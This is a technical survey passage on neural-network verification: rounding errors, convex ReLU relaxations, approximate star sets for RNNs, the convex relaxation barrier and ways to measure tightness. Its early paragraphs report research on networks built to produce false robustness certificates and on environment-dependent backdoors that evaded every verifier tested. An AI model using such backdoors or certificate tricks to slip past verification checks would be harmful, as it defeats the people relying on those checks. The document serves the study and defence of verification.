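Rounding errors can invalidate a proof. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) dimmed images until they only just passed a complete verifier's robustness check, then searched for tiny changes that altered the network's computed classification. They succeeded in 82 of 320 cases. They also tried CROWN, a verifier that over-approximates, on the handwritten digits in their test. It proved 29 of the 32 original images robust but none of the dimmed ones. Its bounds were too loose to certify images so close to the limit, where rounding could have made the result false.

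However, a loose over-approximation does not guarantee that a certificate holds in floating-point arithmetic. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, studied a certifier that overestimates how much a network's outputs can change. On three normally trained image classifiers, Murray found false certificates only at perturbation bounds of about 0.000002 or less. At the usual bounds, 0.141 to 0.3, a search around the certified test images found none. Murray then added a huge constant inside each network and cancelled it in the last layer. This changes almost nothing in real arithmetic but causes large rounding errors in floating point. The altered digit classifier was still 98.33% accurate, yet 24 of its 9,549 certificates at the usual bound were false. For the altered CIFAR-10 network, which classifies small colour photographs, 7.9% of certificates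 were false.

Szász and colleagues built networks that behave normally in one computing environment and misclassify almost everything in another. Every verifier they tested missed at least two of these backdoors. Rounding is therefore much more dangerous when the user does not trust the network's source.

If rounding can move the output by at most δ, a verifier can account for it by widening the enclosure by δ in every direction and checking that the wider enclosure still misses the unsafe region. In the L-shape example, the triangle leaves a gap of 0.5 below the limit on the sum, far more than any plausible rounding error. It leaves no gap below the limit of 1 on the first unit, so any upward rounding could violate that limit.

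Murray similarly bounds the rounding error over the whole input set and requires the network's margin to exceed it. This takes milliseconds per input and lost few certificates except on CIFAR-10. The method covers only feedforward networks and does not yet support sigmoid or tanh, both of which gated RNNs use. In an RNN, each rounded hidden state feeds into the next step, so δ would have to include errors carried forward from earlier steps.

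Avoiding rounding is slow. Zhang and colleagues accepted solver errors of about $10^{-8}$ as insignificant. When they tried a tool with exact arithmetic on versions of their first property, it took more than 20 hours. Verifying the program's code directly is not yet practical either. Manino and colleagues ran eight software verifiers on 912 problems involving neural-network code, and on average the tools gave correct verdicts on 11% of them and wrong verdicts on 3%.

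Rounding can also make a solver report a false counterexample, an input that only seems to break the property. VNN-COMP 2026 therefore reran every reported counterexample in a fixed software environment. If the network's output missed the unsafe region by no more than 0.0001, the tool that reported the counterexample still got its points, but the organisers did not use it to penalise another tool's proof.

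## Building the larger set one time step at a time

At each unstable neuron, the approximate star method covers both pieces of the ReLU graph with one convex shape instead of splitting the star, so it needs only one star per time step. The usual shape is a triangle, which is the tightest convex shape for a single ReLU. Over a whole layer or many time steps, however, a set built from triangles can be much larger than the true reachable set.

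### The triangle and its rivals

Take an unstable neuron with pre-activation $a$, which lies between a negative lower bound $l$ and a positive upper bound $u$. The neuron's output is $y = \mathrm{ReLU}(a)$. On a plot of $y$ against $a$, the possible pairs form a bent line that runs from $(l, 0)$ to $(0, 0)$ and then up to $(u, u)$. The triangle relaxation replaces this bent line with every point that satisfies three inequalities:

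$$y \ge 0, \qquad y \ge a, \qquad y \le \frac{u(a - l)}{u - l}$$

The last inequality keeps $y$ below the chord, the straight line between the two ends of the graph. The triangle's area is $-lu/2$.

Other verifiers use simpler shapes:

| Shape | Condition on $y$ | Area for $l = -1$, $u = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Interval | between 0 and $u$, whatever $a$ is | 2 |
| Parallelogram | below the chord and above a parallel line through the origin | 1 |
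| Two lines | below the chord and above $\lambda a$, with $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 | 1 |
| Triangle | below the chord, above 0 and above $a$ | 0.5 |

The parallelogram comes from verifiers such as DeepZ, which store sets as zonotopes. A zonotope is the image of a box under an affine map, so it is always symmetric about its centre and cannot be a triangle. DeepPoly uses the two-line bound and sets $\lambda$ to 0 or 1, whichever gives the smaller area. With bounds of −1 and 1, both choices give the same area. With bounds of −1 and 3, the area is 2 for $\lambda = 1$ and 6 for $\lambda = 0$, compared with 3 for the parallelogram and 1.5 for the triangle.

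The looser shapes are popular because bounds can be computed from them quickly. To find an upper bound on a later neuron, a verifier with two-line bounds writes that neuron as a weighted sum of earlier ones. It then replaces each earlier neuron with its upper line if the weight is positive and its lower line if the weight is negative. Repeating this back to the first layer leaves one linear function of the inputs, whose maximum over a box takes almost no time to compute. The triangle has two lower edges, and a single substitution can use only one of them, so using the whole triangle requires a linear program.

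Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, estimate that the substitution method's running time grows roughly with the square of the number of layers, which for an unrolled RNN is the square of the horizon. Newer verifiers recover some of the lost precision by tuning the lower line. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) treats each neuron's $\lambda$ as a parameter to optimise.

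### Why no convex set does better for one neuron

The convex hull of a set is the smallest convex set that contains it. To prove that the triangle is the convex hull of the neuron's graph, one has to show that the triangle contains the graph and that every convex set containing the graph also contains the triangle.

The output of a ReLU is never below 0 or below $a$, so the graph satisfies the first two inequalities. For the chord, suppose first that $a$ is negative. Then $y = 0$, and the right-hand side $u(a-l)/(u-l)$ is at least 0 because $a \ge l$. If $a$ is zero or more, then $y = a$, and multiplying the inequality by $u - l$ turns it into

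$$u(a - l) - a(u - l) = l(a - u) \ge 0$$

which holds because $l$ is negative and $a$ is at most $u$. So the triangle contains the graph.

The triangle's corners are $(l, 0)$, $(0, 0)$ and $(u, u)$, and all three lie on the graph. Any convex set that contains the graph therefore contains these corners, the line segments between them and everything inside. No convex set can leave out any part of the triangle. ∎

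Salman and colleagues prove the general version for any bounded activation function on an interval, including smooth functions such as tanh. The convex hull of the function's graph is the region between the largest convex function below the graph and the smallest concave function above it.

The proof takes $l$ and $u$ as given. If the pre-activation ranges from −1 to 1 but the verifier's estimates are −2 and 2, the triangle's area is 2 instead of 0.5.

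### The approximate star algorithm

At each time step, the approximate algorithm of Tran and colleagues works like the exact one except at the unstable neurons.

Suppose that the star has weights $\alpha_1, \ldots, \alpha_m$ and that neuron $j$ is unstable. Its pre-activation is $a_j = c_j + V_j\alpha$, where $c_j$ is the $j$th entry of the centre and $V_j$ the $j$th row of the matrix of basis vectors. The algorithm then does three things:

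1. It sets the $j$th entry of the centre and of every basis vector to zero, which removes the old value of that coordinate.
2. It adds a new weight $\alpha_{m+1}$, with a basis vector that is 1 in position $j$ and 0 elsewhere. The neuron's output is now $\alpha_{m+1}$.
3. It adds the triangle's inequalities as constraints on the weights:

$$-\alpha_{m+1} \le 0$$

$$V_j\alpha - \alpha_{m+1} \le -c_j$$

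$$\alpha_{m+1} - \frac{u}{u-l}V_j\alpha \le \frac{u}{u-l}(c_j - l)$$

The last constraint in the published pseudocode has a misprinted right-hand side, but the comment next to it gives the correct inequality. *Generalizing neural network verification to the family of piece-wise linear activation functions* (Antal, Ábrahám and Masara, 2025) restates the step correctly and extends it to other piecewise linear activation functions, such as leaky ReLU, which has a small positive slope for negative inputs and whose hull is also a triangle.

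The old weights stay in the star after the neuron's old value is replaced. The new weight can vary within the triangle, but the triangle's edges depend on the old weights, which still represent the inputs. Two neurons that respond to the same input therefore remain linked, which would not be the case if each neuron had its own interval.

Let the network have $n$ hidden units and read $q$ numbers per step, with $k$ constraints on each input set. Each step adds at most $n + q$ weights and $3n + k$ constraints. At horizon $T$ the hidden state's star has at most

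$$T(n + q) \text{ weights and } T(3n + k) \text{ constraints.}$$

An output layer with $p$ ReLU units adds up to $p$ weights and $3p$ constraints. The algorithm does not carry these to the next step. With eight hidden units, 40 inputs, 20 outputs and a horizon of 20, there are at most 980 weights and 540 constraints, not counting the constraints on the inputs. The exact method produces smaller stars, but there could be $2^{180}$ of them.

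Much of the remaining computation goes into finding the bounds $l$ and $u$. Finding them precisely takes two linear programs per neuron, up to 320 for the hidden units in this case, and the programs grow with every step. Tran and colleagues let the user replace some of these programs with quick estimates, which saves time but enlarges the triangles.

### Step 1 of the example

In the example network, the pre-activations at step 1 are $\alpha_1$ and $-\alpha_1$, both with bounds −1 and 1, so the algorithm adds a weight for each neuron:

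$$\alpha_2 \ge 0, \qquad \alpha_2 \ge \alpha_1, \qquad \alpha_2 \le \frac{1 + \alpha_1}{2}$$

$$\alpha_3 \ge 0, \qquad \alpha_3 \ge -\alpha_1, \qquad \alpha_3 \le \frac{1 - \alpha_1}{2}$$

The hidden state is now $(\alpha_2, \alpha_3)$. Adding the two upper bounds cancels $\alpha_1$ and leaves $\alpha_2 + \alpha_3 \le 1$. Neither weight can be negative, so the hidden state lies in the triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1).

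The star also contains all of that triangle. For any point $(p_1, p_2)$ in the triangle, setting $\alpha_1 = p_1 - p_2$ satisfies all six constraints. For example, the upper bound on $\alpha_2$ becomes $p_1 \le (1 + p_1 - p_2)/2$, which simplifies to $p_1 + p_2 \le 1$. The star is therefore exactly the triangle, which is the convex hull of the L-shape, so no convex over-approximation could be tighter at this step.

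On the same step, intervals produce the unit square, which has an area of 1, compared with 0.5 for the triangle. Parallelograms produce a hexagon with an area of 1.25, which includes impossible points with negative coordinates, such as (1, −0.5). The hexagon is larger than the square, but it is enough to prove that the two units never sum to more than 1, and the square is not. Two-line bounds with a slope of 0 happen to give the same triangle as the star, while a slope of 1 gives an area of 1.5. Both slopes gave an area of 1 for a single neuron, so the area of one neuron's relaxation does not reliably predict the size of the set that several neurons produce together.

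### How far "tight" holds

Tran and colleagues write that their approximate algorithm provides "a tight overapproximation of the exact reachable sets" and, in a figure caption, call the triangle the tightest of the available shapes. Antal and colleagues also describe the method as the tightest possible relaxation of ReLU. The proof above supports this for one neuron with known bounds, but it does not extend to a layer.

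If the example network's input weights are $(1, 1)$ instead of $(1, -1)$, both units receive $x_1$ at step 1 and always give the same output. The exact reachable set is then the line segment from (0, 0) to (1, 1). This set is convex, so a method that was tight for layers would return it unchanged. The star algorithm instead returns a quadrilateral with corners (0, 0), (0.5, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 0.5). When $\alpha_1$ is 0, each neuron's triangle allows any output from 0 to 0.5, and no constraint makes the two outputs equal. A verifier using this set could not prove that the outputs are always equal, or even that they always stay within 0.4 of each other.

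The triangle can be improved even for a single neuron if the verifier looks at the neuron's separate inputs instead of only their sum. Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues (2020), in *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited*, describe the convex hull of a neuron whose inputs vary over a box. Take $y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2)$ with both inputs between −1 and 1. The pre-activation ranges from −2 to 2, so the triangle's upper edge is $y \le (x_1 + x_2 + 2)/2$. At $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = -1$ this allows an output of 1, though the true output is 0. The hull has two upper constraints instead:

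$$y \le x_1 + 1, \qquad y \le x_2 + 1$$

Both bounds are valid. The first holds because $x_1 + x_2$ and 0 are both at most $x_1 + 1$. The average of the two bounds is the triangle's upper edge, so together they are at least as tight as that edge, and at the point $(1, -1)$ they force the output to 0.

The difficulty is that a neuron with $d$ inputs can need as many as $\lceil d/2 \rceil \binom{d}{\lceil d/2 \rceil}$ upper constraints, as Tjandraatmadja and colleagues show. For a recurrent unit that reads eight old hidden values and 40 new inputs, $d$ is 48 and the maximum is about $8 \times 10^{14}$. A verifier can add constraints as it needs them instead of listing them all, because it can find one that a given point violates, if there is one, in time proportional to $d$. In experiments on feedforward image classifiers, a fast algorithm built this way outperformed the best possible verifier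 restricted to triangles.

### The convex relaxation barrier

Salman and colleagues put many existing verifiers into a common framework, in which each activation function gets its own convex relaxation. They proved that none of these verifiers can give a tighter bound than the one obtained by using the optimal relaxation for every neuron (the triangle, for a ReLU) and solving the relaxed problem exactly. They call this limit the convex relaxation barrier. It also applies to a family of verifiers that use the dual, a related optimisation problem that had seemed as if it might give tighter bounds.

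Reaching the barrier for ReLU networks means using all three sides of every triangle and computing every $l$ and $u$ with linear programs. Salman and colleagues did this for feedforward image classifiers on a cluster of 1,000 machines, using more than 22 years of processor time. The table covers three networks with two hidden layers of 100 units, trained on handwritten digit recognition. It gives the percentage of test images that each method failed to prove both correctly classified and robust.

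| Training | ε | Exact solver | Triangles, solved exactly | Fast two-line method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.02 | 13.5% | 26.4% | 35.1% |
| On adversarial examples | 0.03 | 5.8% | 10.0% | 13.4% |
| To be easy to verify | 0.1 | 14.5% | 17.2% | 18.3% |

The exact solver was limited to an hour per image and did not always finish on the first two networks. It found definite failures for 10.2% of images on the normally trained network and 4.2% on the adversarially trained one, so the true values lie between these figures and those in the table. On the normally trained network, therefore, at least 12.9% of the images were robust but could not be proved so even with the best use of triangles. The third network shows that training can greatly shrink this gap.

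The same barrier limits the approximate star algorithm. When the algorithm computes every bound by linear programming, it solves the same relaxed problem on the unrolled RNN, and using quick estimates instead can only loosen the result. Salman and colleagues did not test any RNNs, but they say recurrent networks are likely to be a problem because loose bounds in one layer loosen the bounds in every later one.

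The triangle can fairly be called "tight", but the term is misleading for the reachable set of a whole RNN. The hardness results concern the worst case, whereas the barrier affected ordinary trained networks with only two hidden layers.

### Relaxing several neurons together

A verifier can get past the barrier by using constraints that involve several neurons at once, called multi-neuron relaxations. In the example with two identical units, the constraint $\alpha_2 = \alpha_3$ would reduce the quadrilateral to the correct line segment. An early method of this kind, k-ReLU, applies to groups of up to $k$ unstable neurons.

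These relaxations allow exact bounds for more functions. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (2023) examines piecewise linear functions of one variable with finitely many pieces. With triangles or DeepPoly's bounds, some ReLU network can represent each convex function of this kind and still get exact bounds. Multi-neuron relaxations extend this to all such functions, convex or not, using a single-layer network. For functions of two variables, triangles cannot give exact bounds for any ReLU network that computes the larger of two numbers.

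The extra constraints add a lot of computation, and their number can grow exponentially with the size of the group. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) therefore proposes using a heuristic to pick a small set of neurons, writing joint constraints for those, and relaxing the rest one at a time.

Even unlimited joint constraints within each layer would not make the method exact. Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, prove this for an idealised verifier that computes the convex hull of every layer perfectly. The original example network illustrates the reason. Suppose a later layer uses the hidden state $(p_1, p_2)$ after step 1 to compute

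$$|p_1 - 0.5| + |p_2 - 0.5|$$

which takes four ReLU units. On the L-shape, one of the two coordinates is always 0, so the result is never below 0.5. The convex hull of the L-shape also contains (0.5, 0.5), where the result is 0. Constraints on the later layer cannot remove that point from the earlier one, so the verifier cannot prove any lower bound above 0. Mao and colleagues give a similar example with a true minimum of 1 and a provable bound of at most 0, and they show that other networks make the gap as large as one likes.

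Mao and colleagues call this limit a universal convex barrier. It remains even if the verifier handles any fixed number of adjacent layers together, because a network can always have more layers than that. It also holds for sigmoid and tanh networks.

They also found two ways around this limitation. The first rewrites the network with extra ReLU neurons that leave its function unchanged but make perfect layer-by-layer hulls exact. This takes a polynomial number of extra neurons, and no such rewriting works for single-neuron relaxations in general. The second divides the input set into convex pieces and analyses each separately. In the example network, a single cut at 0 recovers the exact L-shape. Too many cuts bring back the exponential growth that the approximation was meant to avoid.

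### When adding the new input loses nothing

The Minkowski sum that adds the new input can also introduce error, because it is exact only if that input is independent of the past. The usual input boxes meet this condition, so with them all the excess in the approximate star comes from the triangles used to relax the neurons.

If the new input depends on the past, some pairs of old hidden state and new input are impossible, but the Minkowski sum still includes them. Proofs based on the resulting set remain valid, but the set may be too large even if the verifier treats every neuron exactly, so the verifier could report a counterexample that no input produces.

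For example, a badly calibrated sensor may add the same unknown offset at every step. Using a separate box for each step lets the offset change between steps. The verifier can avoid this by using the same weight for the offset at every step.

Feedback from the output to the input has the same effect. Suppose the example network's output is minus half the sum of its hidden values and becomes its next input. At step 2, the first unit receives half the sum of the old hidden values plus the new input, which always cancel to 0. After step 1, the sum of the hidden values lies between 0 and 1, so a verifier that treats the two terms as independent adds [0, 0.5] to [−0.5, 0] and gets a pre-activation range of [−0.5, 0.5]. The neuron therefore appears unstable, although its pre-activation is always 0.

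With star sets, the verifier can avoid the error by writing both terms with the same weights. It then adds the matching basis vectors instead of placing the two lists side by side, so the terms cancel as they should. *NNV* (2020), which describes the tool that Tran and colleagues build on, uses shared weights to keep the link between a physical system and the neural network that controls it. Zhang and Xu do something similar for closed-loop RNNs with an operation they call the constrained product, which keeps only the pairs of hidden states that come from the same initial state.

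Ignoring dependencies between hidden states can also loosen the bounds for stacked recurrent layers, even when the network has no feedback and its inputs are independent. At step 2, the upper layer combines its previous hidden state with the lower layer's new one, and both depend on the input at step 1. Suppose each layer has one unit, both units start at 0, and every input $x_t$ lies between 0 and 1. The lower unit computes a running total, $r_t = r_{t-1} + x_t$, and the upper unit computes $s_t = \mathrm{ReLU}(r_t - s_{t-1})$. After step 1 both units equal $x_1$, so at step 2 the upper unit computes $(x_1 + x_2) - x_1 = x_2$, which is at most 1. If the verifier treats $r_2$ and $s_1$ as independent, it combines $r_2 = 2$ with $s_1 = 0$ and gets an upper bound of 2.

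Three of the six speaker-recognition networks in the main experiments of Tran and colleagues have two recurrent layers, but their published algorithm covers only one. Using its Minkowski sum unchanged in the upper layer would double-count the weights that the two hidden states share. The verifier has to identify those weights and count each of them once.

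## How tightness is defined and measured

Researchers who call an enclosure tight may mean that it is the smallest set of a given shape, that it is numerically close to the exact reachable set, or that it is small enough to prove the property at hand. An enclosure can be tight in one sense and loose in another. The unit square is the smallest box that contains the example network's L-shape, but it also contains (1, 1), which is at a distance of 1 from the nearest reachable point. The square is small enough to prove that the first unit never exceeds 1, but not that the sum never exceeds 1.5.

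### The smallest set of a given shape

*Scalable Forward Reachability Analysis of Multi-Agent Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2023) defines the tightest enclosure as the polytope of smallest volume that contains the reachable set. For a ReLU network whose inputs come from a box, that polytope is the reachable set's convex hull.

Many verifiers restrict the shape further. Chen, Preciado and Fazlyab (2022), in *One-Shot Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Dynamical Systems*, study networks that take their own output as the next input. They fix the directions of the enclosure's faces in advance, so the verifier only has to find how far out each face lies. The support function of a set $S$ gives the best position for a face with direction $c$:

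$$\rho_S(c) = \max_{x \in S} c^\top x$$

The smallest enclosure of $R$ with the face directions $c_1, \ldots, c_N$ is then

$$\{x : c_i^\top x \le \rho_R(c_i) \text{ for } i = 1, \ldots, N\}$$

For the L-shape, the four directions left, right, down and up give the unit square. The two units never sum to more than 1, so adding the direction (1, 1) cuts the square down to a triangle. This triangle is the convex hull, so no further direction can remove points like (0.5, 0.5), which lie outside the L-shape. *Provable Bounds on the Hessian of Neural Networks* (2024) states more generally that finitely many directions give an outer approximation of the reachable set's convex hull.

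Two verifiers can therefore both produce the tightest set of their chosen shape and still differ greatly in how much they include beyond the reachable set. In practice, a verifier rarely produces the tightest set, because $\rho_R$ is unknown and the verifier uses an upper bound instead. Chen and colleagues call one such enclosure tighter than another if it lies inside the other.

### How far the enclosure is from the exact set

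Let $R$ be the exact reachable set, $E$ an enclosure of $R$, and $B$ the unsafe region. The first four measures below describe the size of $E$ or its excess over $R$, and the last two describe what $E$ can be used to prove.

| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Volume ratio | $\mathrm{vol}(E) / \mathrm{vol}(R)$ |
| Hausdorff distance | $\max_{e \in E} \min_{r \in R} \lVert e - r \rVert$ |
| Interval width of coordinate $i$ | $\max_{e \in E} e_i - \min_{e \in E} e_i$ |
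| Gap in direction $c$ | $\rho_E(c) - \rho_R(c)$ |
| Certified inputs | number of test inputs for which $E \cap B = \varnothing$ |
| Largest certified perturbation | largest ε for which $E \cap B = \varnothing$ |

The Hausdorff distance between $E$ and $R$ is the distance from $R$ to the point of $E$ farthest from it. The general definition, given in *Approximation of reachable sets using optimal control and support vector machines* (2014), also includes the distance from $E$ to the point of $R$ farthest from it, and takes the larger of the two. This second distance is zero for an enclosure because $E$ contains all of $R$.

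The next table applies the measures to the L-shape and three enclosures of it. The hexagon is the set that parallelogram relaxations produce on the same step. All four sets grow in proportion to ε, and the last two rows follow from this.

| Measure at step 1 | L-shape (exact) | Triangle | Square | Hexagon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.25 |
| Area divided by exact area | undefined | undefined | undefined | undefined |
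| Hausdorff distance from the L-shape | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Interval width of each unit | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Largest sum of the two units | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Largest value of first unit minus second | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Largest ε that proves the sum is at most 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| Largest ε that proves the difference is at most 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.8 |

The triangle lies inside both the square and the hexagon, so it is at least as tight as either by every measure. How much tighter it is depends on the measure, since it has half the area of the square but the same interval widths.

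Neither the square nor the hexagon contains the other, and which is tighter depends on the measure. The square has the smaller area and narrower intervals, but the hexagon has the smaller Hausdorff distance. Using the hexagon, a verifier can prove the limit on the sum for larger perturbations than it can using the square, but the reverse is true for the limit on the difference. When neither set contains the other, a claim that one verifier is tighter means little unless the measure is stated.

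Each measure also has its own limitations. The volume ratio is undefined when the exact set has zero volume, which can easily happen with ReLU. For example, if one hidden unit always outputs zero, the reachable set is flat in the full space of hidden states. The ratio is defined at step 2 of the example, where the exact set is the triangle, with an area of 0.5, plus two spikes along the axes that reach out to 1.5. Its convex hull has an area of 1.125, so the ratio is 2.25. The spikes add nothing to the exact area, even though the first unit takes its largest values there.

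Volume ratios are also hard to compare across networks of different sizes. If a box is 10% wider than the tightest box in every coordinate, the ratio of their volumes is 1.21 for two hidden units and about 13,800 for 100. Taking the $n$th root for $n$ units gives 1.1 in both cases.

If the Hausdorff distance is δ, the enclosure is enough to prove every property whose unsafe region is more than δ away from the reachable set. This is a worst-case guarantee, and the enclosure may be enough to prove much more. The triangle, for example, has a distance of 0.5 but is still enough to prove that the sum never exceeds 1, with no margin. The distance depends on the units, so changing one coordinate from metres to millimetres can change which of two enclosures looks better. Finding the exact distance also takes a lot of computation, because it requires every piece of the exact reachable set.

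Computing the interval widths of a polytope enclosure requires solving only two linear programs per coordinate. However, the widths ignore relationships between coordinates, which robustness usually depends on. A classifier's prediction stays correct as long as the output for the correct class is higher than each of the others, so checking robustness requires bounds on the differences between outputs.

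For a property of this kind, a limit $b$ on a weighted sum $c^\top x$, the gap in direction $c$ is the width of the range of true limits that the verifier cannot prove, $\rho_R(c) \le b < \rho_E(c)$. With the square, for instance, it cannot prove any limit on the sum that is at least 1 but below 2. An enclosure can have zero gap in every direction and still not be exact. The triangle has no gap in any direction, but the verifier cannot use it to prove that the two units are never both at least 0.4.

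### Estimating the error without the exact set

Tran and colleagues, writing about feedforward networks, point out that it is hard to tell how conservative an over-approximation is without an exact result to compare it with. They see this as one reason to develop exact methods. They expect an approximation that is already very loose on a small network to be far looser on a deep one, because the error accumulates over the layers. However, a close fit on a small network does not guarantee a close fit on a large one.

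Zhang and Xu could compare the exact and approximate sets for a closed-loop RNN because the model of their two carts had at most nine unstable neurons over the steps they analysed. They plotted both sets on the same axes for steps 2 to 5, and the exact sets lie inside the approximate ones, as they must. However, they give no numerical measure of the excess, and the plots show only two of the four state variables. Such a projection can hide much of the excess. For example, a plot of the first unit alone would show the same interval, from 0 to 1, for the L-shape, the triangle and the square.

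For larger networks, one can bound the reachable set from both sides. Every value that the network actually produces lies in $R$, and $R$ lies in $E$. If $S$ is a set of such values, then in any direction $c$

$$\rho_S(c) \le \rho_R(c) \le \rho_E(c)$$

In a given direction, the enclosure overshoots the reachable set by at most the difference between the verifier's bound and the largest sampled value. This difference is the verifier's excess over the true maximum plus the amount by which the samples fall short of it.

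At step 1 of the example, the sum of the two units equals $|x_1|$. The largest sum among ten random inputs is about 0.91 on average, and the square allows a sum of 2, so the estimated overshoot is about 1.09, while the real overshoot is 1. A gradient-based attack would push $x_1$ to 1 or −1 from almost any starting point, reach a sum of 1 and give the correct overshoot.

*Efficient Reachability Analysis of Closed-Loop Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2021) turns samples into a single score for systems with feedforward controllers:

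$$\frac{\text{area of the enclosure}}{\text{area of the smallest box around the samples}} - 1$$

By this score, dividing the input set into 16 cells and analysing them separately made the reachable sets ten times tighter than those of an earlier method, in half the computing time. According to the paper, sampling can miss reachable states, which makes the box too small and the score too high. Using a box can also make scores misleading. With enough samples from the L-shape, the box approaches the unit square, which then scores a perfect 0, while the triangle scores −0.5, as if it had left out half of the reachable set.

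Hamelbeck and Schiffer (2025), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification for Recurrent Neural Networks via Convex Relaxation*, bound an RNN's Lipschitz constant from both sides in this way. Unlike a reachable set, this constant is a single number, the largest factor by which the network can magnify a change in its inputs and initial hidden state. They trained 100 tanh RNNs to predict the water levels in three connected tanks. For each, they computed a certified upper bound and two lower bounds, one from ten million random pairs of inputs and one from a gradient search with five starting points.

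At a sequence length of 1, the certified bound was less than 1% above the result of the gradient search. For long sequences, the difference settled at about 30%, so the bound's true error there is between 0 and about 30%. Hamelbeck and Schiffer think that most of the difference comes from the certified bound, because approximations compound from step to step, but the experiment cannot rule out that the search missed worse inputs.

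Random sampling gave much lower values than the search, and the difference grew with the sequence length. The worst cases occupy a tiny part of the input space, and the input space grows with every step. Hamelbeck and Schiffer warn that the random estimate can make a network seem less sensitive than it is. It would also have made their certified bound look looser than it is, so they compared the bound with the values from the search instead.

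A Lipschitz constant $L$ also gives an enclosure of the reachable set. If the whole perturbation has length $\delta$, the output moves by at most $L\delta$. The 30% figure does not apply to this enclosure, because the constant has to cover the most sensitive input sequence. For a less sensitive sequence, the ball of radius $L\delta$ can be far larger than the reachable set inside it.

### Why tighter neurons can make a looser network

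A verifier choosing bounds for thousands of neurons cannot easily optimise the final set directly, so it usually optimises a local measure, such as the area between the upper and lower lines around each activation function. Zhang and Xu use the area of a neuron's triangle to decide which neurons to treat exactly, and call it a heuristic.

*Provably Tightest Linear Approximation for Robustness Verification of Sigmoid-like Neural Networks* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) shows that bounding lines with a smaller area between them can give a worse result. Its example is a feedforward network with two inputs between −1 and 1 and two hidden neurons, which is robust if a certain output is always positive. The activation function is the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, and both pre-activations range from −2 to 2. One pair of lines minimises the area around the sigmoid, and these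 lines are parallel and close to the curve over the whole range. The other pair, which gives the better result, consists of the tangents at the two ends of the range.

| Lines around each sigmoid | Area between them | Range of each neuron | Range of the output | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest area | 0.22 | 0.064 to 0.935 | −0.079 to 6.073 | not proved |
| Tangents at the ends | 1.37 | 0.119 to 0.881 | 0.177 to 5.817 | proved |

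The tangents enclose about six times as much area as the parallel lines and still prove the property. They are far from the curve in the middle but touch it at −2 and 2, so they do not overestimate the neuron's range. The parallel lines overshoot at both ends. The area counts every pre-activation equally, but the final bound depends on the relaxation at the one input where the relaxed network reaches its minimum or maximum. Choosing the lines to optimise the output bounds directly produces a mixture of the two kinds and a range of 0.307 to 5.693, which is tighter than either kind gives alone.

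The signs of later weights also matter because they determine which of a neuron's two lines the verifier substitutes when it bounds an output. Tightening the other line does not improve that bound. A purely local measure does not account for any of this.

In three dimensions, two approximations with equal volume can differ in whether they lead to a proof. *Tighter Truncated Rectangular Prism Approximation for RNN Robustness Verification* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two pairs of planes that enclose the same surface.

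Zhang and colleagues tested how much the choice matters in trained networks by running three verifiers on 20 sigmoid networks and comparing the average perturbation each could certify over 100 images. VeriNet, which minimises area, did best on 13 networks, and DeepCert, which chooses its lines by a different rule, did best on the other seven. Their averages never differed by more than about 3%, though differences on individual images can be larger.

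They then tracked the intervals through the layers of two of these networks. On the network where VeriNet did better, its intervals became narrower than DeepCert's in most of the later layers, and on the other network they became wider. This suggests that the widths of intermediate intervals predict the final result better than areas do, but two networks are not much evidence.

A local improvement reliably helps if the new relaxation lies inside the old one. Replacing every parallelogram with the triangle inside it, while keeping the same bounds $l$ and $u$, only removes points from the relaxed problem, so its exact solution cannot get worse. In the sigmoid example, neither pair of lines lies inside the other, and comparing areas is misleading in the same way as for the square and the hexagon.

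Zhang and colleagues prove that choosing lines neuron by neuron gives the tightest output bounds in a special case, where all weights after the first layer are non-negative and each input's first-layer weights all have the same sign. The lines must preserve each neuron's range and have the smallest area among those that do. All neurons then reach their extremes at the same input, so the exact ends of their ranges combine into an exact end of the output's range. The example RNN violates this condition because its input weights are 1 and −1. For general networks with two or more hidden layers, finding the best lines is a non-convex optimisation problem for which Zhang and colleagues know of no efficient algorithm.

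### Counting certified inputs

Papers on RNN robustness often report the number of test inputs that a verifier certifies. This count measures how often the enclosure is tight enough to prove the property, which is what matters to a user, and it can be computed without the exact reachable set. However, it depends heavily on the test used.

Lin and colleagues verify long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), a type of RNN with gates that control what it stores. They draw 100 images of handwritten digits, skip any the network misclassifies and count how many of the rest they can certify. Proofs that take more than two minutes count as failures, so the score also depends on speed. The table shows the lowest and highest counts among eight variants of their verifier on the same network.

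| ε | Fewest certified | Most certified |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 97 | 97 |
| 0.008 | 93 | 97 |
| 0.011 | 81 | 97 |
| 0.014 | 54 | 96 |
| 0.017 | 23 | 76 |
| 0.020 | 7 | 64 |

Comparing verifiers at a single ε can make them look equal or very different, depending on the ε chosen. With four time steps per image, the eight variants look identical at the smallest ε, but at the largest the best certifies nine times as many images as the worst. An ε that is too large also hides differences. On an LSTM that reads each image in seven time steps, no variant certifies more than three images at an ε of 0.020.

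The horizon has a similar effect. With 32 hidden units, one layer and an ε of 0.012, increasing the horizon from four time steps to seven lowers the count from 83 to 53 for the verifier of Lin and colleagues, and from 45 to 14 for the earlier verifier Prover. But the two horizons use separately trained networks, so the verifiers alone do not account for the drop. The network can matter as much as the method. When the number of hidden units doubled from 32 to 64, Prover's count rose from 45 to 81, even though the larger network has more neurons to approximate.

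Lin and colleagues did not vary the training method, which can matter a great deal, as it did for the image classifiers of Salman and colleagues. A high count may therefore mean that the network is easy to verify rather than that the enclosures are tight.

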